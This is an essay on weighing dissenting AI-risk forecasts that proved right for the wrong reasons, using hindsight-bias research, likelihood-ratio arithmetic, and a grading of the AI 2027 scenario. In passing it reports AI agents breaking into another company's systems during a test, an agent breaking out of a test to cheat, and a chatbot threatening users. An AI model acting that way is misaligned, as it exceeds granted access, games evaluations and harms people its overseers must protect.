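# How to weigh dissenting expert forecasts about AI risk that were right for the wrong reasons

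## What being right for the wrong reasons means

A forecaster is right for the wrong reasons when the predicted event happens, but by a causal path that the reasons given at the time did not support. Afterward, the forecaster who points to the event and the critics who point to the reasons are both citing facts. An institution deciding how much to trust the same person's next warning has to give the success some weight, but it is not obvious how much.

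Artificial intelligence (AI) is a prominent recent case. For years, a small group of researchers and policy experts has warned that AI systems could escape human control and, in the worst scenarios, kill most or all people. Critics call them "doomers", though many in the group prefer to be called advocates of AI safety.

### Dismissal in 2025, return in 2026

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said these narratives had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon reach a godlike superintelligence. Sacks saw the opposite, with five American companies' models scoring similarly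 on tests and repeatedly overtaking one another. He added that this could change. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, disputed the timing instead, saying the notion that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a machine that can do whatever humans can do) was imminent was "now effectively proven wrong".

The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted both men in a feature for MIT Technology Review that December, and reprinted its opening in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Talk of an AI bubble was widespread, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, had disappointed many users. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and found them unshaken, though most said they now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case "isn't about imminence". If he is right, Krishnan's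 objection does not apply. The dismissals continued into early 2026, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quoted the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the doomers' forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong".

Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Other developers soon disclosed similar episodes. By September, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr, Bloomberg was writing that the doomers were back in the foreground after seeming to lose the argument for most of two years. Futrelle (2026) stated the lesson in the title, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

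Critics replied that the events were not the ones that had been forecast. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the talk of rogue agents an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition.

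People who see a vindication also disagree about what was vindicated, and two of them credit the same people with incompatible forecasts. Pueyo (2026) writes in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* that doomers had feared a malicious AI would escape onto the internet, and that one had now done so, "right on script". The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, also sees a match, though at much lower stakes. But he says the doomers had long argued that a machine needs no malice to do terrible harm, only a task and no regard for anything else.

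### Five terms

A quarrel of this kind is hard to settle while the words are loose, so it is worth fixing a few of them.

A *forecast* is a dated claim about the future, best given as a probability for an event that someone can later check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, came close to this in September 2026 when he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Philip Ball reports in Prospect. Coxon gave a date but no probability, and because he wrote only "could", no outcome would prove the claim wrong.

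A forecaster's *stated reasons* are the evidence and causal story they gave at the time of the forecast. Reasons supplied after the event do not count, however good they are.

A *route* is one of several mutually exclusive causal paths to an event. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) covers the most discussed routes: nuclear war, engineered disease, and misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a version of the disease route in which humans, not an autonomous AI, carry out the attack. If an expert forecasts mass deaths from AI and cites only misalignment, but terrorists cause them by using an AI model to design a pathogen, the expert is right about the event but wrong about the route.

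*Resolution* is the judgment of whether the forecast event happened, made under rules fixed as far as possible in advance. Suppose the question is whether an agent that breaks out of a test to cheat on it counts as having escaped human control. Pueyo would say yes, and Techdirt would object to the question. They each apply their own rule unless both accepted one beforehand.

Finally, a forecaster's *track record* is all of their checkable forecasts, including the failures and the events they missed. Shariatmadari (2025) notes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those warning about AI risk, once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". His track record includes that claim as well as any of his forecasts that can be checked in 2026.

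### Outcome and reasons

Whether a forecast came true is a separate question from whether its reasons were sound. Reasons are sound if, at the time, they supported the event about as strongly as the forecaster claimed. For example, a mechanic who has measured a badly worn timing belt might put the chance that an old red car will break down before spring at 60%, while a neighbour predicts the breakdown because they think red cars are unlucky. If the car breaks down, both were right, but only the mechanic had sound reasons.

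| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Right: the car breaks down** | The mechanic measures the worn belt and gives 60%. The belt snaps in February. | The neighbour says that red cars are unlucky. The battery dies in January. |
| **Wrong: the car keeps running** | The mechanic measures the same wear on another car and gives 60%. The belt lasts until spring. | The neighbour says the same of another red car. It runs all winter. |

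The mechanic's forecast fails in the lower row even though the mechanic made no mistake. If 60% is the correct figure, four in ten such cars get through the winter, and the owner of one of them will think the garage was trying to sell a belt. The neighbour can be right by chance. If two in ten cars of that age break down every winter from one cause or another, that is the *base rate*, the frequency with which events of this kind happen anyway. A man who condemns every old red car will be right about two times in ten while knowing nothing, and he will seem able to predict breakdowns if he mentions only those two.

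One case does not fit the table well. Suppose the mechanic measures the belt, correctly finds that it is worn, and predicts a breakdown, but the car breaks down because the battery dies. A careless reader would put him in the top left cell because his reasons were sound and his forecast came true. He was still right for the wrong reasons, since the belt did not cause the breakdown. The difference between his case and the neighbour's luck matters for the next warning, because the mechanic still knows about belts and this belt may still snap.

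Critics of the AI warnings complain that the reasoning was bad and that the events of 2026 came from something else, and they often make both complaints at once. Answering one doesn't answer the other. Anyone judging a forecaster has to mark results and reasoning separately. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the writer Dan Luu recalls doing this in 2022 for a group of well-known futurists, whom he found generally wrong on both.

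### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

How much should one success change an adviser's standing? The standard tool has two parts. The *prior probability* is how likely a view seemed before the new evidence came in. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that one view gave to what was then observed, divided by the probability that the other view gave it. Multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and the result is the new odds:

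odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

An owner who does not trust the garage and cannot inspect the belt might give the mechanic's diagnosis of a worn belt a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4. The chance of a breakdown by spring is 60% if the belt is worn and the ordinary 20% if it is fine. If the car does break down by spring, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability that the mechanic was right about the belt rises from 20% to about 43%.

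The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 cars that the mechanic says have worn belts. Twenty do, and 12 of those break down. The other 80 have sound belts, and 16 of those break down. The mechanic was right about the belt in 12 of the 28 cars that broke down, or 43%. A breakdown should make the owner much more confident in the diagnosis, up from 20%, though it is still somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

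She opens the bonnet and finds a dead battery. Suppose batteries and other parts stop 20% of these cars first, whatever the state of the belt, and a worn belt stops another 40%. A breakdown from some other part was then equally likely on both views, so the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 20, or 1, and she returns to her original 20%. Learning the cause of the breakdown has cancelled the update she made when she learned that the car had broken down. This happens only because the two views agree about the other parts. If the mechanic had also said something distinctive about the battery, the ratio would not be 1.

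The same reasoning applies to warnings themselves. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in the New York Times that when leading AI figures talk in apocalyptic tones, we shouldn't infer that they have seen evidence we haven't. Many of them come from the rationalist movement, a subculture concerned with clear thinking, where people have always talked about AI that way. Singal calls this a silly argument that discounts people for being odd. He is right that oddness proves nothing, but Newport is partly right too. If someone would raise the alarm with or without new evidence, listeners learn very little from the alarm itself, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The reasons that person gives for the alarm can still be very useful.

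### Record and reasons as grounds for trust

An institution can trust a forecaster because of the track record or because of the reasons. People tend to pick whichever suits them.

A judge can use a track record without understanding the subject, but track records are less informative in this field because the events that matter most are rare or have never happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that were supposed to end civilisation but have not. That is a fair reason for a low prior, but it is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Palladium acknowledges that each prediction has its own internal reasoning, to be evaluated apart from the trend. Shariatmadari writes that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a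 serial doom-monger, and still be right".

Unlike a track record, a forecaster's reasons bear directly on the next claim. But the institution asked for advice because it could not judge the matter unaided, and a fluent argument can contain a false step that only a specialist would notice. Ball complains that public debate is poorly equipped to criticise the claims of scientists and technologists. Reasons can also be accurate but irrelevant. Sacks may well have been correct that the leading models performed similarly in August 2025. That counted against a forecast of one dominant system, but it had little bearing on whether agents from one of several rival companies would break into another firm's servers.

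When there is little track record and the reasons are hard to assess, people judge a forecast by who made it. Ball thinks the press believed Coxon and Hubinger largely because they build the technology. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, instead pointed to self-interest, telling CityNews that doomsday arguments tempt the laboratories because they help with recruitment. Knowing about inside access and self-interest can help the institution decide what to examine more closely, but neither shows whether a forecast is true.

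### Believing, acting, restoring

An institution should decide separately whether to believe a forecast, whether to act on it, and whether to give the forecaster a role again, but institutions often reduce all three decisions to whether the forecaster was right.

Whether to believe that something will happen depends only on how probable it is. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr reports that the median AI expert said 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by the end of the century, while the median superforecaster (a generalist selected for measured accuracy on short-range questions) said 0.1% and 2.4%. Given these estimates, an institution should not believe that the catastrophe will happen.

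An institution might still act, because the decision also depends on what is at stake and what the precaution costs. The labour-market researcher Molly Kinder has observed that societies regularly go to great lengths to avoid risks both less likely and less harmful than this one. The institution also doesn't need to accept the warners' story first. Breakthrough Journal rejects the idea of agents with a will of their own, but says there is reason for concern because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The car owner can likewise pay for a new belt at a 20% chance of failure, if a snapped belt would wreck the engine.

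The decision to listen to a forecaster again is about future questions. It depends on the forecaster's whole record, how they reason and handle mistakes, and whether they know things the institution doesn't. This is separate from whether to accept a particular forecast. A car owner may follow a mechanic's advice to replace a belt but have another garage do the work. She may also reject a mechanic's advice but keep going to him because he took measurements before giving it. Bloomberg's September piece made a similar distinction when it brought the doomers back into the foreground but answered "probably not" to whether AI will kill everyone.

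## Establishing what was forecast and whether it happened

All three decisions depend on knowing what the person forecast and whether it happened. Supporters and critics usually rely on memory or a headline, and each side remembers the version that suits it. Checking the original forecast against what happened takes longer and sometimes gives no clear answer.

### From the original words to a rule

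The best starting point is the text the forecaster published, and its date, because paraphrases quickly drift from the original. In 2025 Krishnan dismissed the notion of "imminent" AGI. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of Lovely's MIT Technology Review feature, translates this as "inevitable" AGI and turns Sacks's doomer "narratives" into forecasts. A quiet 2025 could count against AGI being imminent, but it could hardly show that AGI would never come.

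The next step is to separate the forecast's event, date, probability and reasons. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a forecast whose parts are fairly easy to separate. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would stop people going about life normally, perhaps because they were dead, enslaved, or suffering the collateral damage of bioweapons or major wars. The date and probability are clear, but the event is harder to separate from the reasons because Shlegeris made AI misalignment part of it, so the same disruption from another cause would not count.

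A supporter and a critic then need to agree on resolution rules, such as how to establish that misalignment was the cause and whether a month without electricity counts as the forecast event. They can test whether they agree by ruling separately on a few invented cases. Loose terms leave a lot of room for reinterpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who forecast "human-level AI" without defining it could choose between dates 69 years apart.

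Often the event has already happened by the time anyone thinks of rules for judging the forecast. The forecast's supporter and critic can still draft rules from its original text alone, then test them on the years before it was published. Suppose a rule counts the forecast as correct if an AI system merely did something its developers did not want. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, so by that rule a warning published in 2024 predicted nothing new. If the supporter and critic cannot agree on a rule, the institution should record both rules and both results.

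Rules can also specify what evidence would later change a verdict. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside reader grades eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay on AGI by 2027 and states what evidence would reverse each grade.

### Why the judges should not know the author

The people who decide whether the event matches the forecast should not know who made the forecast. Ideally, they should settle what the forecast means before they learn what happened, because knowing the outcome changes how people read earlier evidence.

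The classic experiments on hindsight date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how several hundred students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence reporting the outcome, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

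Among English-speaking students, those who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those told no outcome. In all 24 comparisons across the passages and classes, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts they considered important. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who thought the British had won rated the importance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

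Fischhoff then asked 80 other students, who had read an ending, to answer as if they had not. They still overrated the likelihood of the reported outcome by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and those who had read an ending overshot by 8.7 points. Anyone who asks in late 2026 what a reasonable official should have foreseen in 2025 has much the same task. The warning will look more obvious than it was, which gives too much credit to the person who made it and too much blame to the people who ignored it. The person who made it can also get too little credit, if colleagues decide that everyone knew.

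People's memories of their own forecasts are also unreliable. In research described by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84% of subjects questioned three to six months after forecasting recalled higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened.

The effect may be weaker than Fischhoff found. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. But hiding a name takes very little effort, so it is worth doing even if the bias is modest.

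Complete blinding is often impossible. Most people who follow AI had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face within weeks, and some famous forecasts are recognizable from a single line. A workable substitute is to give the judges a plain account of the event and a shuffled set of dated statements without names, including some from the dismissers and some about other events. The judges then rate how well each statement fits the event. If a vague warning fits the other events equally well, its fit with this one is weak evidence.

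### Partial hits

Many forecasts turn out partly right, and the institution should record them that way. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they count as full hits.

It is usually better to grade the parts of a forecast separately than to give the whole forecast partial credit. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report was the leading forecast of AGI in the early 2020s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its disputed assumptions have held up, but its headline date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Cotra's assumptions matter to an institution studying the growth of computing power, and her date matters to one planning a budget.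 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, divided his own record in a similar way. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes him as calling his side "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. His assessment may well be accurate, but he chose the categories after seeing the results.

### "Only the timing was off"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and asked many of them about the ones that failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes their defences. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly worked. Others said that only the timing was off, or that the conditions they had attached to the forecast were never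 met. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate the Soviet Union than to underestimate it.

Any of these can be true. Coups, for example, do sometimes nearly succeed. But Tetlock was suspicious because experts often said they had been almost right when their forecasts failed, and rarely said they had been almost wrong when their forecasts succeeded.

AI warners use the defence about timing, and most of those Lovely interviewed in 2025 had moved their dates back a little. Dismissers can use the same defences. From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* claims that its writer had argued for years that diminishing returns in machine learning were inevitable. Since "inevitable" gives no date, the writer can respond to any year of rapid progress by saying that the slowdown is late. The same piece says the right question was never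 whether AI was going too fast. Someone who believes that can call a failed reassurance the right mistake, because at least it did not hold the industry back. Anyone who promised that AI agents would not go rogue can borrow Techdirt's complaint about the word "rogue" and say that the conditions for the forecast were never met.

When a forecaster says that only the timing was off, an institution can ask for a new forecast that gives a date and the probability of the event by then. It does not have to settle whether the defence is sincere. The old forecast stays on the record as a miss.

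### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story gives dates for many events but no overall probability. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, put his own median date for AGI at 2031 when it was published, so it would be wrong to record that its authors expected AGI in 2027.

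In February 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these comparisons:

| | In the scenario | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
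| Lead over nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For the measures with numbers, the authors estimated a pace of progress. In its simplest form the calculation is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time reality took to reach it

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later. OpenAI took about six months, so by this simple measure its valuation grew a third as fast. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. The authors averaged these relative speeds within categories, then across categories, and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

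The pace can be converted back into dates. The scenario's take-off runs from full automation of coding at the start of 2027 to superintelligence at the end of that year, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range the authors reported. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

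The single figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the authors grouped predictions into categories so that it would not dominate. Averaging all 15 equally would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The treatment of METR's time horizon is more awkward. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. This grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. A grader who starts from the published text should use the line on the graph and mention the error beside the grade.

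The lowest score was 17%, for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to a revised estimate of the starting level. After the scenario was published, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its figure for early 2025 had therefore been too high. The low score came largely from misjudging how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025, and only partly from misjudging how fast that would change.

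The pace score assumes that reality is moving along the scenario's path and measures only how fast, so it leaves out most of what people argue about. A pace of 65% does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true. Nor does it indicate whether AI systems will turn on their makers in 2027, which the authors could not yet grade. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) presented the grading as a delay in the likely arrival of AGI, to between 2029 and 2032. The closest figures in the authors' own text are their median forecasts for a narrower event, the full automation of coding, which are 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

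They also judged their non-numerical predictions, where self-grading is riskiest. In the scenario, coding agents took instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They found no especially large amount of this, but gave themselves credit for the "spirit" of the prediction because people were using agents with less supervision, which a stranger might not have done. A reader objected below the article that the authors had never defined "frequently" in their prediction that companies would frequently update their models, and suggested a B or B minus.

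On the other side, they published their workings, called one of their successes easy, and admitted that the race between companies was closer than they had predicted, a point their critic Sacks had stressed in August 2025. They also chose the less flattering of the two averages. This is much better than most forecasters manage, but it doesn't replace an outside judge, which is why Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testing of influential forecasting models. The choice of evidence can also matter a great deal. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, the technologist Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) finds the systems far behind the scenario, and falling further behind between June and October 2026.

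### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was speeding up AI research by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. The group had sharply changed its view, and all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have its best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at only 50%.

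Their main evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) describes in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding that to the original speed of 1 gives the 1.7. With other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 AI's contribution would be close to zero. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that.

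One quantity in *AI 2027* is running ahead, at one company and on an uncertain estimate. This does not cancel the February score, which covered many more measures. The authors' later forecasts also belong on their record. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their timelines had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. If METR is right, the scenario did better on this point than the model its authors later built to improve on it.

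The superhuman researcher is still a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 at under 50%.

### Verdicts before the due date

Krishnan's "proven wrong" was a fair description in 2025 of anyone who had forecast AGI for 2024. A forecast for 2027 was not yet due, and Hubinger's forecast for the next decade will not be due until 2036. Disappointing evidence can make such a forecast less likely to come true without proving it wrong.

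Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance of happening within three years, spread evenly at 10 percentage points a year. If the first year passes without the event, 90 of the original 100 points remain, and 20 of those are for the event happening in the next two years. Its probability is now about 22%, roughly a quarter lower than before. A critic who says at that point that the forecast has failed is ignoring the 22% chance that the event still happens by the deadline.

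By October 2026, the disappointment of summer 2025 looked premature for other reasons. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that most forecasters, himself included, had expected slower progress than occurred. This shows why that summer was a poor time to decide whether Krishnan was right about AGI, though he may still turn out to be right.

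Forecasts have been judged too early in other disputes as well. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* points out that Chinese companies released powerful models and no worldwide hacking of the Pentagon followed. That counts against anyone who forecast such hacking by then, but it is weak evidence about later years. Wolfe's July 2026 headline described AI predictions as failing to come true. One prediction she discussed was the May 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030.

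A record therefore needs a column for forecasts that are still open, with each one's due date. The scorecard for the 2024 essay puts two of the essay's eight predictions in such a column, as too early to grade. Each forecast has to be graded when its date arrives. If 2027 ends without the take-off forecast in *AI 2027*, that date counts as a miss, even if the take-off begins the following spring.

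## Comparing the stated reasons with what caused the event

The car owner returned to her original confidence after learning that the battery was dead only because both views gave a dead battery the same chance. A *dissenter*, an expert whose forecast differs markedly from those of most relevant experts, may disagree with them a little about one route to the event and enormously about another. The credit the dissenter deserves then depends on which route the event took.

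### Scoring the route

Suppose a dissenter gave an event a 40% chance while mainstream experts gave it 5%. Nearly all the dissenter's reasons concerned route A. The event then happened by route B.

| | Route A | Route B | Event by either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 35% | 5% | 40% |
| Mainstream | 1% | 4% | 5% |

An official who records only that the event happened divides 40 by 5 and gets a likelihood ratio of 8. A colleague who also records how it happened divides 5 by 4 and gets 1.25. If the institution had previously given the dissenter's view a 10% chance of being the better guide, the prior odds were 1:9, and the two officials reach very different results:

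event only: 1/9 × 8 = 8/9, and 8 ÷ (8 + 9) = 47%

with the route: 1/9 × 1.25 = 1.25/9, and 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 9) = 12%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 disputes like this one, with the dissenter's figures correct in 100 and the mainstream's in 900. In the dissenter's 100, the event happens 35 times by route A and 5 times by route B. In the other 900, it happens 9 times by route A and 36 times by route B. The dissenter's figures are therefore correct in 40 of the 85 cases where the event happens, or 47%. Among the 41 cases where it happens by route B, they are correct in 5, or 12%. If the event had come by route A, the dissenter's share would have been 35 out of 44, or 80%.

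The second official's figure is better because it uses more of what the institution knows. The dissenter thought that if the event happened, there was a 12.5% chance that B would be the cause, while the mainstream thought there was an 80% chance. Learning that B was the cause therefore multiplies the odds by 12.5/80, or about 0.16, which undoes most of the earlier multiplication by 8.

Suppose neither side changes its figures and the institution must decide whether to spend money guarding against route A next time. Before the event, it put the probability of route A at 4.4%, an average of the two views weighted by its trust in each. If it ignores what caused the event, its weight on the dissenter becomes 47% and the probability rises to 17%, whereas accounting for the cause gives a weight of 12% and a probability of about 5%. Ignoring the cause could therefore lead the institution to spend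 heavily on a danger about which it had learned almost nothing.

A hostile critic can always find some detail that the dissenter missed, such as the day of the week the event happened. A missed detail counts against the dissenter only if the dissenting and majority views differed about it beforehand.

Most dissenters never divide their forecast between routes, so judges have to do it for them, ideally without knowing which route occurred. Judges may reasonably disagree about the split, and the result is sensitive to it. The following figures keep the dissenter's total at 40% and the mainstream's chance for route B at 4%.

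| Dissenter's chance for route B | Likelihood ratio | Weight on the dissenter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 12% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |

If the judges can't narrow the range, the institution should keep it. The first row also shows that a dissenter can lose standing even when the event happens, if they had said it would hardly ever happen that way.

### The objection from many routes

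A dissenter may reply that route A was only an example. Suppose an inspector warns that a warehouse will probably burn down and mentions the wiring, but a cigarette starts the fire. If his whole case was bad wiring, he was right for the wrong reasons. But if he also wrote that the sprinklers were broken and the floor was soaked in solvent, so any spark would start a fire, the cigarette fits his reasons quite well, even though he never mentioned smoking.

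The objection can be correct, and the calculation can account for it. Suppose the dissenter had put 10% on route A and 30% on all other routes together, while the mainstream had put 1% and 4%. If neither side had singled out route B, the fair comparison is 30 to 4, a ratio of 7.5, and the dissenter keeps nearly all the credit. If the mainstream had put its whole 4% on B while the dissenter spread 30% evenly over six possibilities, the dissenter gave B only 5%. The ratio is then 1.25 again, and the dissenter loses credit because the mainstream forecast was more specific.

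To claim the larger ratio, the dissenter needs evidence from before the event. The best evidence is a dated statement that presents the named route as an example and gives a probability for the others. Without such a statement, the stated reasons can still support the claim if they describe a weakness common to many routes, like the broken sprinklers, and investigators find that it contributed to what happened. The dissenter's recommended precautions are also evidence, because someone who asked for working sprinklers, rather than only new wiring, was worried about fire from any cause. The claim fails if a colleague raised route B at the time and the dissenter dismissed it.

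Even a well-documented general warning must rule out some outcomes to count in the dissenter's favor. If the dissenter wrote only that something would eventually go wrong, most of the mainstream would have agreed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Much of the argument about AI misalignment warnings is about whether particular scenarios were forecasts or illustrations, so the wording and date of each one matter.

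### Luck in the evidence and luck in the result

Philosophers discuss accidental success of this kind as *epistemic luck*. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to show the right time. He has a reason for his true belief, but the same glance ten minutes later would have misled him. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used cases with this structure to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In *Epistemic Luck* (2005), Duncan Pritchard distinguishes being lucky to get good evidence from being lucky that a belief is true given the evidence. A detective who happens to overhear a confession has the first kind of luck, which doesn't undermine her conclusion. The man with the clock has the second kind, so his success is no reason to trust his method. To tell which kind a forecaster had, the institution can imagine small changes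 in circumstances and ask whether the same reasoning would still have led to a true forecast.

### Good evidence with a wrong mechanism

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. His claim was mostly about the past, but later scientists could check it much as they would a forecast. He matched rock formations across the Atlantic and pointed to fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, in both southern Africa and South America. To explain the movement, he suggested tidal forces and a slight push away from the poles caused by the Earth's rotation. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak, and many geologists rejected drift altogether. In the 1960s, researchers established that new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and that the continents travel as parts of moving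 plates.

Wegener was right for the wrong reasons only if the mechanism he proposed counts as one of his reasons. The fossils and rocks supported continental drift regardless of what moved the continents, and in the 1929 edition of his book he acknowledged that nobody had yet properly explained the forces. His critics made the larger mistake of thinking that disproving his mechanism also disproved his evidence.

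An institution that employs someone like Wegener should take seriously his later claims that rest on the same sort of evidence, such as claims about which other coastlines were once joined. It should trust him less on anything that depends on the mechanism, including how fast continents move. Wegener thought that measurements showed Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year, but the true figure is a couple of centimetres.

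### A false theory with true predictions

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, claimed in *Worlds in Collision* (1950) that Venus began as a comet ejected from Jupiter and passed close to the Earth in historical times. According to Time's *Venus on the Loose*, he relied mostly on ancient myths, none of which clearly described such an event. Yet he made some surprising predictions that came true. *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus* (1962), a letter to Science by the Princeton physicist Valentine Bargmann and the Columbia astronomer Lloyd Motz, gives the dates, though both men disagreed with Velikovsky's theories.

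Velikovsky wrote in his book that the surface of Venus must be very hot. As late as 1959 one astronomer calculated a mean surface temperature of 17.5°C, but by 1961 observations pointed to almost 600 kelvin (more than 300°C). In a lecture at Princeton in October 1953, Velikovsky said that Jupiter probably emitted radio noise and suggested that someone investigate. He left copies of the lecture with Bargmann and Motz soon afterwards. In April 1955 two researchers at the Carnegie Institution announced that they had accidentally detected strong radio signals from Jupiter.

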